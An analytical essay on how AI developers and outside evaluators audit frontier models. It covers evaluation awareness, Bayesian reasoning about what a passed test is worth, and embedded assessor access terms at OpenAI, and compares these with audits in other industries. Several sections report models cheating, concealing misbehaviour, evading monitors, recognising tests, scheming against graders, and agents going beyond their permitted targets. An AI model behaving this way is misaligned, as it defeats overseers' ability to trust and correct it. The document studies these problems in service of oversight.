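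Newer models often mention being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more than earlier models. For the more capable Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting mentions misses some of it. Different measures can also give conflicting results. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another Anthropic model, the blogger thezvi notes that mentions of testing had risen while a separate automated measure indicated the opposite trend.

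OpenAI's figures for Astra show that how often its reasoning showed awareness of being tested varied widely between tests. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, the rate was 9.6%, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's more artificial scenarios, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because awareness was so high and Apollo had only three days for its tests.

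Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that UK AISI's hacking exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the 12% overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then gone beyond their permitted targets. UK AISI was still running experiments to find out which explanation fits Astra.

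When a model recognises a test, one honest response is to set the test aside. Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often recognised them as tests (passage reproduced in Willison, 2025). An auditor who does this avoids a misleading pass but still doesn't know how the model would behave if the scenario were real.

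### Better behaved or better hidden?

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch more serious problems, such as a model that seeks power or pretends to share its developer's aims. METR said it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

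Astra came out less than three months later with fewer visible faults. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, the company's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training, which may be right. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test.

That comparison removes only the awareness that the models wrote down, and Astra has more control over what it writes. When researchers told it to alter its reasoning text, such as by avoiding certain words, it succeeded 60.9% of the time at one typical length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors.

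Some evidence also counts against the darker reading. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and in one sabotage test a specialised monitor that saw all of the model's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. A model that can hide something when asked also may not choose to do so on its own. But a well-aligned model and a model that hides its faults would both produce fewer flags, so counting flags can't distinguish them.

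### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure an auditor depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous and uses a test that safe models pass 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass 60% of the time, the probability after a pass is

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 14%.

If dangerous models pass only 5% of the time, it is

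(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.01 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1%.

Two auditors could each truthfully report that a model passed a test that nearly all safe models pass, even though one result barely lowers the probability that the model is dangerous and the other almost rules out danger.

A second pass adds little evidence if a model passes both tests for the same reason. If dangerous models pass each of two unrelated tests 60% of the time, the auditor's estimate that the model is dangerous falls from about 14% after one pass to about 9% after two. If a dangerous model passes because it recognises tests in general, it will probably pass both, and the estimate stays near 14%. If dangerous models pass as often as safe ones, the estimate stays at the initial 20% after any number of tests.

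Nobody knows how often dangerous models would pass safety tests. To measure this directly, evaluators would need a set of frontier models they already knew to be dangerous in the relevant way. Until they have one, they have to estimate the rate by judgement, so auditors who agree on every test result can reasonably disagree about how safe a model is.

### Where the evidence is stronger

Failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. In the calculation above, a failure raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 67% if dangerous models pass 60% of the time, and to about 83% if they pass only 5% of the time. A failure can be conclusive evidence of a dangerous capability, because a model that has carried out a cyberattack in a test is able to carry out that attack.

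Auditors still need to check that a failure is real. Souly and colleagues used an AI model to look for sabotage in their transcripts, and every flagged case that human reviewers checked was a false alarm. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, by Kumari, describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic made a related point, that AI judges may overlook harmful information or favour models from their own company. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about Anthropic's own graders. People can review the flagged cases, since there are usually few of them, but this doesn't catch the cases that the AI judge missed.

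Tests for misuse are also easier to interpret than tests for misalignment, at least in principle. An auditor testing for misuse only has to find the abilities that criminals could find, which may be much less than the model's full ability. The auditor can also have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. A misaligned model isn't limited to what people can find, so it could use abilities or methods that no evaluator thought to look for.

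The advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and it is smaller against a government with large resources. Barnett and Thiergart also thought in 2024 that existing misuse tests were extremely likely to miss important threats. The November 2026 paper suggests the problem remains. Anthropic warned that single-question tests miss harm that emerges over a conversation. In its example, a user plans a romance scam through a series of harmless-looking questions. The case for misuse testing is good in theory, but nobody has shown that current tests reliably outperform determined attackers.

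More realistic tests help detect common problems. OpenAI's replay used real work, and an AI judge comparing Astra's simulated runs with the originals mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). The replay therefore provides useful evidence about how Astra behaves in everyday coding, but little about how it behaves in rare situations that staff never gave the model.

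Access to a model's internals could reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't write this down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi cites an experiment from early 2026 in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, and other results changed little. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or it might use its suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, in which case suppressing the signals had disabled a safeguard. The method can show that awareness of a test affects behaviour, but not yet how the model would behave outside tests.

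If a model deliberately underperforms, evaluators with deeper access can also train it on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software flaws, where people can supply examples. But it can't draw out an attack that no human has thought of, because nobody has examples to train on.

Training records may show how a model came to pass its tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests during later training, and that internal features related to testing became more active. OpenAI likewise found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the finished models would have missed both trends. Neither trend proves that a model learned to hide anything, but an auditor can use them to judge when to distrust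 an improving score. METR says that ordinary pre-release tests cannot check whether models are just getting better at evading monitors, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

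## How independent are the auditors, and what may they see?

Outsiders can examine a developer's training records and internal systems only if the developer allows it, and developers have so far set most of the terms. As of early December 2026, the evaluators going into OpenAI control the conclusions they publish. But OpenAI decides which models and records they see and which employees they may freely interview, and it can ask them to remove evidence from their reports.

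### What the terms change

If a developer claims to log every action of its internal AI agents, an evaluator who can only query the model through an external interface cannot check the claim. An evaluator who receives a month of logs can search them for gaps, but may never learn of a second system whose agents leave no logs. To find that system, the evaluator would have to search the company's infrastructure or hear about it from an engineer.

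The contract also affects what the public learns after an evaluator finds a problem. If the developer can remove confidential details, the public may read that monitoring is "incomplete" without learning whether it misses one agent in a thousand or one in three. If the evaluator can't mention the deletions, readers won't know that anything is missing. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to choose the milder of two accurate descriptions.

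In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically granted confidential access through individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely saw the terms. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and outcome of the work. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days with a model, while others have had less than a week before release, which leaves little chance to repeat a strange result or fix a faulty test.

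### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" doesn't tell a reader how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

- AAL-1 is the best that AI auditing had achieved when they wrote. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
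- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems and processes.
- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

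To check the developer's claim that it logs every agent, an AAL-1 auditor would rely mostly on the company's own description of its monitoring. An AAL-2 auditor would examine the logs and question the staff who run the system. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't running unlogged agents on a hidden cluster of computers. Nobody can yet do this, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons.

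The embedded assessments of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. The assessors have had more access to internal code and staff than evaluators usually had in January, but each assessment has covered only one incident, one monitoring system or one set of tests, and AAL-2 also requires a broad view of the company. They look like AAL-2 access applied to a small part of a developer.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so the findings described an older version by the time the public read the summary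 in October.

### Apollo's case for looking earlier

Auditors can have good access to a model but get it too late. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, when a misaligned model could start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Third, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

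Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) develops the argument using the case of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and conceals its intentions or abilities. To escape the final tests, a scheming model must judge when misbehaviour is safe well enough that it never does anything blatant under supervision. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, the model may not yet meet both conditions. A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, might write openly about fooling its graders even if the finished model never does.

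Evaluators could test checkpoints without seeing any training data. With deeper access, they could also inspect the data and the tasks on which the developer rewarded the model. They could then see whether training had accidentally rewarded deception, and whether the cause was one bad data set or an incentive spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo worries that development teams will favor whichever explanation offers the easiest fix.

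Evaluators could also review the decisions a developer makes during training. Suppose staff notice a checkpoint reasoning about how to trick its grader, and they train it on examples of more wholesome reasoning, after which the bad reasoning disappears. Each such fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer has selected for a model whose reasoning looks clean, whether or not its aims have changed. An evaluator who saw only the finished model, or even all of the training data, could miss this.

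Developers have a commercial reason to fix problems that make a model worse as a product. They have much less reason to check whether a model that works well is scheming. Apollo therefore doubts that companies will welcome these assessments as free debugging, since outsiders are most useful for finding problems that the company gains least from looking for.

Companies object, with good reason, that this access exposes some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that a person could explain in a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping all analysis on its own computers and limiting what leaves them. But it can't make an evaluator forget a new training method, so it has to rely on confidentiality agreements, as companies already do with financial auditors.

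Apollo's argument is plausible but unproven. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has a confirmed case of scheming to practise on. Nor does anyone know how much of the repair work described above is too much. Apollo also intends to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers agreed to them. Evaluators could work while training continues, without delaying the release, which should make the idea easier for a company to accept. But it also means that an assessment would not slow anything unless someone acted on a bad result.

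### What outsiders have seen so far

The best-known test of deeper access is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let in two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, at first for two days. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days, far too few to read all the material.

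The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Charnock and colleagues note that the team also could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team could study records of what the agents under investigation had done, but couldn't rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see whether it would do the same. That makes any explanation of their behaviour much harder to test.

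The separate review of OpenAI's monitoring covered a narrower subject in more depth. Besides the flaw that could hide agents' actions, METR and Redwood found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The contract allowed OpenAI to redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

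These reviews support the view that outsiders with internal access can find problems that no test of a released product would reveal. Apollo, citing METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, adds that an evaluator needs to know whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to a warning. A company's use of AI to build AI is also hard to see from outside. In November, an NPR story mentioned a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. The report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

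### From the pledge to the contracts

On 12 September 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In its open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum set out what such a promise should mean. GovAI, a research organisation, did the same in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which it published on 21 September.

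OpenAI published its own priorities a day later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The table compares the pledges, the evaluators' requests and the November terms.

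| Term | September pledges | What the Forum and GovAI asked for | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access | Training, deployment, safeguards and serious incidents (Forum); at least agent monitoring, agent permissions and alignment (GovAI) | A separate subject for each assessor, with selected models and records |
| Length | Ongoing at Anthropic | Continuous (GovAI) | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce, one training run for METR |
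| Staff interviews | As for an employee | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Approved staff for Apollo, which may ask for others |
| Internal messages | As for an employee | Messaging channels listed as an option (GovAI) | No access to Slack, the company's chat system |
| Redaction | Not covered by "employee-like access" | Narrow grounds, such as security, privacy and trade secrets | OpenAI may request removal of confidential or non-public information |
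| Publication | Not covered by "employee-like access" | Findings and evidence (Forum), at least quarterly (GovAI) | Two reports from Apollo; one from Transluce, with nothing on internal-only models |

"Employee-like access" describes only what an evaluator may see. An ordinary employee can't publish what they find at work, so an evaluator's right to publish needs its own clauses.

The November terms give assessors less access than Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its staff will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They may request more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals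 affected its conclusions.

METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

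Apollo received the most time and people, with six evaluators for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions they will study: whether training encourages models to undermine their safeguards, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, data and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or trade-secret reasons, but not just because the information looks bad.

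The restrictions on interviews are harder to defend than those on data. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who worries that managers have ignored a problem might be the most useful person to interview, but would have to raise the problem with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack.

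Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says the monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap, but if the logs for that weekend are outside the agreed period, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report that the system was off. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip presented as fact. That concern is reasonable, but an evaluator could address it by labelling gossip as unconfirmed.

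OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact trade secrets "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the clause could cover most of the evidence. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a further loss, because studying those models is a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. Both assessors won the right to explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood lacked in the summer. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take unresolved disputes directly to the committee.

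Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi calls it closer to contract work. He welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

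### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, were harsher. They argued that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, and Balesni said none of his colleagues had a good answer when he asked, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

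The three people OpenAI just dismissed know its systems and saw some of the negotiations, though they may hold a grudge. The company reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, employees now have a reason to say less to the new assessors, even if they are on the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, drew a similar conclusion from the terms alone.

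OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The reply is partly reasonable, since Apollo itself recommends expanding access gradually. But the Forum and GovAI had both published detailed conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had proposals to work from even without an official standard.

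Developers also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, especially evaluators who work inside several companies and learn from all of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, separate work areas, staff vetting and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks without limiting which safety questions the evaluator can ask. The fear of leaks explains OpenAI's controls on devices and data much better than it explains the refusal to publish any result about an internal model, since many such results would reveal nothing a competitor could use.

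Other companies have made promises with fewer published details. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, before the September pledges, and covered only part of the company's agent monitoring. Amodei's pledge of an ongoing arrangement promises a longer commitment than OpenAI's pilots, but its value will depend on the same clauses about staff, records and publication. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

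In early December the six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might use to judge the companies.

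### Conflicts of interest

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and more information about release decisions. They hadn't settled the details when the first pilot began, so Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much Transluce sees next time. METR was waiting for agreement on its second assessment, and Apollo described its pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

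An evaluator that loses access loses the project, and it may also fall behind on how frontier systems work and lose staff to organisations that still have access. This matters even if the developer never threatens anyone. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report, but funding can't make up for lost access.

Close working relationships can also weaken an auditor's independence. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test its training against scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. The experience should help Apollo's researchers know where to look, but it could also make them slower to question methods they helped to examine. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned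 the idea down, which counts in favour of its independence, but the possibility of another offer still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

The evaluators have also helped write the standards for their own work. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, and Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter. Two GovAI researchers, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Freund, contributed to both that paper and GovAI's own. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists. The deeper and more frequent audits they demand would be more rigorous, but would also give evaluators more work and influence.

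OpenAI's power to approve individual evaluators could also influence the results. It can screen Transluce's staff on the sensible grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a former OpenAI employee who left after a dispute might know best where to look and also be the easiest person to reject on one of those grounds.

Evaluators have responded mainly by publishing rules. Under the Forum's conditions, no frontier developer may own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Transluce will describe its working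 conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the Forum that METR adopted for its May report.

These rules work best on an individual's conflicts, such as owning shares in a developer. They do less about an organisation's need to be invited back, or about a donor who funds an evaluator and also holds a stake in the company it reviews. Disclosure at least lets readers judge how much to trust a finding. Using several evaluators may help more, because one could report a problem that another plays down. But OpenAI's four assessors mostly cover different subjects, so they will have few chances to contradict each other.

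### Who could do the Illinois audits

From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Firms that already certify security and quality controls could apply for the work, since they know how to sample records, question managers and defend an opinion in court. Technical evaluators could also apply, since they know how a model might evade a monitor or why a low test score could be wrong.

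Because this is a compliance audit, certification firms could do much of the work, but judging the quality of a developer's tests takes different skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise, so a certification firm might lead an audit and hire a group like METR for the technical parts.

The chief executive of Schellman, an established cybersecurity assessment firm, criticised a "giant loophole" in the White House Accord in a Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Her firm sells AI assurance services of the kind she discusses, so it would probably benefit from stricter requirements.

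Technical staff are likely to be the scarcer resource. Apollo's pilot needs six people to study one subject at one company. A team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would require 36 people working all year, or 108 to cover the three areas that Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum. The three embedded reviews between March and August 2026 had places for six researchers in total. Developers also compete for the same specialists and can generally pay more. Not every audit needs a team as large as Apollo's, and AI tools may speed up some of the work, though the Hugging Face investigators found them unreliable.

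Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to help increase the supply of auditors without lowering their quality. They also want an oversight body with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. They suggest that, in the meantime, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of how well auditors perform. If AI companies paid for much of this work, they would be funding the evaluation of their own auditors.

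Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its auditor, so an auditor who reports a serious breach risks losing a client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is a common fund into which each developer would pay a fee, perhaps based on revenue or training computation. An independent body would choose the auditors and pay them from the fund, so a developer couldn't dismiss a tough auditor or give the next contract to a friendlier firm.

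The cost would be small for these companies. If 36 specialists cost $500,000 each per year, the total would be $18 million, or $3 million for each of the six companies. That is 0.0075% of revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion a year. Deciding who would run the fund is harder. If the developers controlled its board, they would collectively regain the influence each had given up, and a government-run fund could come under political pressure to go easy on favoured companies.

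A fund also wouldn't give an auditor the right to read internal messages or speak to an engineer in private. Illinois requires developers to give auditors all necessary materials, but an auditor's access will depend largely on who decides what is necessary when the two disagree.

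## How well have audits worked in other industries?

Audits in other industries have worked best when the audited company could not choose or pay its auditor, someone else rechecked the auditor's work, and a regulator punished bad results. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers tested an arrangement much like the common fund that could pay AI auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

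Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could lose its certificate for false reporting and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

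*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, about half of the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules while the others kept the old system. The new rules differed in four ways.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
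2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

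The researchers also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system and found that its audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for dust particles in chimney gas, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the repeat readings placed only 19% there. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

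Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant complied in 29% of readings across all pollutants. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, auditors still placed 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

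The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

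The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. They probably responded more because an honest audit exposed them to much harsher penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

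Plants also had reason to take these threats seriously. The regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment. It had paid much less attention to audit reports, which it considered too inaccurate to use. Manufacturers sued to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the programme and ordered the regulator to act on the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The ruling applied to plants in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have made plants more afraid of accurate reports.

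The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, higher pay without re-checks would let auditors pocket the money, and re-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient. They warn that the benefits could fade after two years if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

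### Choosing where to inspect

More inspections on their own achieved much less. In a second experiment with the same regulator, government inspectors visited randomly chosen plants twice as often, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

Duflo and colleagues blame this result on poor targeting. It doesn't show that inspections without penalties are useless, because the regulator could still punish the plants it visited. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. In the economists' model, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure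 is simulated, so it is less certain than the measured results.

Assigning auditors at random therefore helped by stopping plants from choosing friendly ones, but choosing at random where inspectors should look wasted effort. An AI auditor who finds a suspicious gap in one set of logs similarly needs the freedom to follow it into another system. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 limit that freedom, because the company selects the models and records.

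### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Financial rules also encouraged or required banks and funds to hold highly rated bonds. An issuer therefore needed a high rating whether or not it was accurate.

Before the financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds backed by the repayments. They divided the bonds into layers, with the top layer repaid first. A bank could make more money if a larger share of the pool earned the highest rating, AAA. It could show its plan to several rating agencies, collect their preliminary opinions and hire the most generous one. It could also adjust the pool until it just met an agency's requirements, much as auditors in Gujarat reported readings just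 below the limit.

An agency that insisted on stricter terms could lose the fees for that deal and the bank's later ones. The agencies also made the honest and common mistake of underestimating the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. When prices fell, bonds that looked like separate investments failed together. The official American inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's, one of the three dominant agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

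Bias is hard to separate from bad forecasting in these figures, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that bias played a part. One compared two teams at the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

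New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 that required issuers to pay credit rating agencies upfront. This made it more expensive to ask several agencies and use only the highest rating. But issuers still chose whom to hire for the next deal, so agencies still had a reason to please them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees legally acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

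Boeing wanted airlines to move pilots from older 737s to the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Early in development, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed conditions. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. It could act on a reading from a single sensor.

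The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived them about it. The officials therefore left MCAS out of their report on pilot training, and it was also missing from airlines' manuals and training.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the problem could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so.

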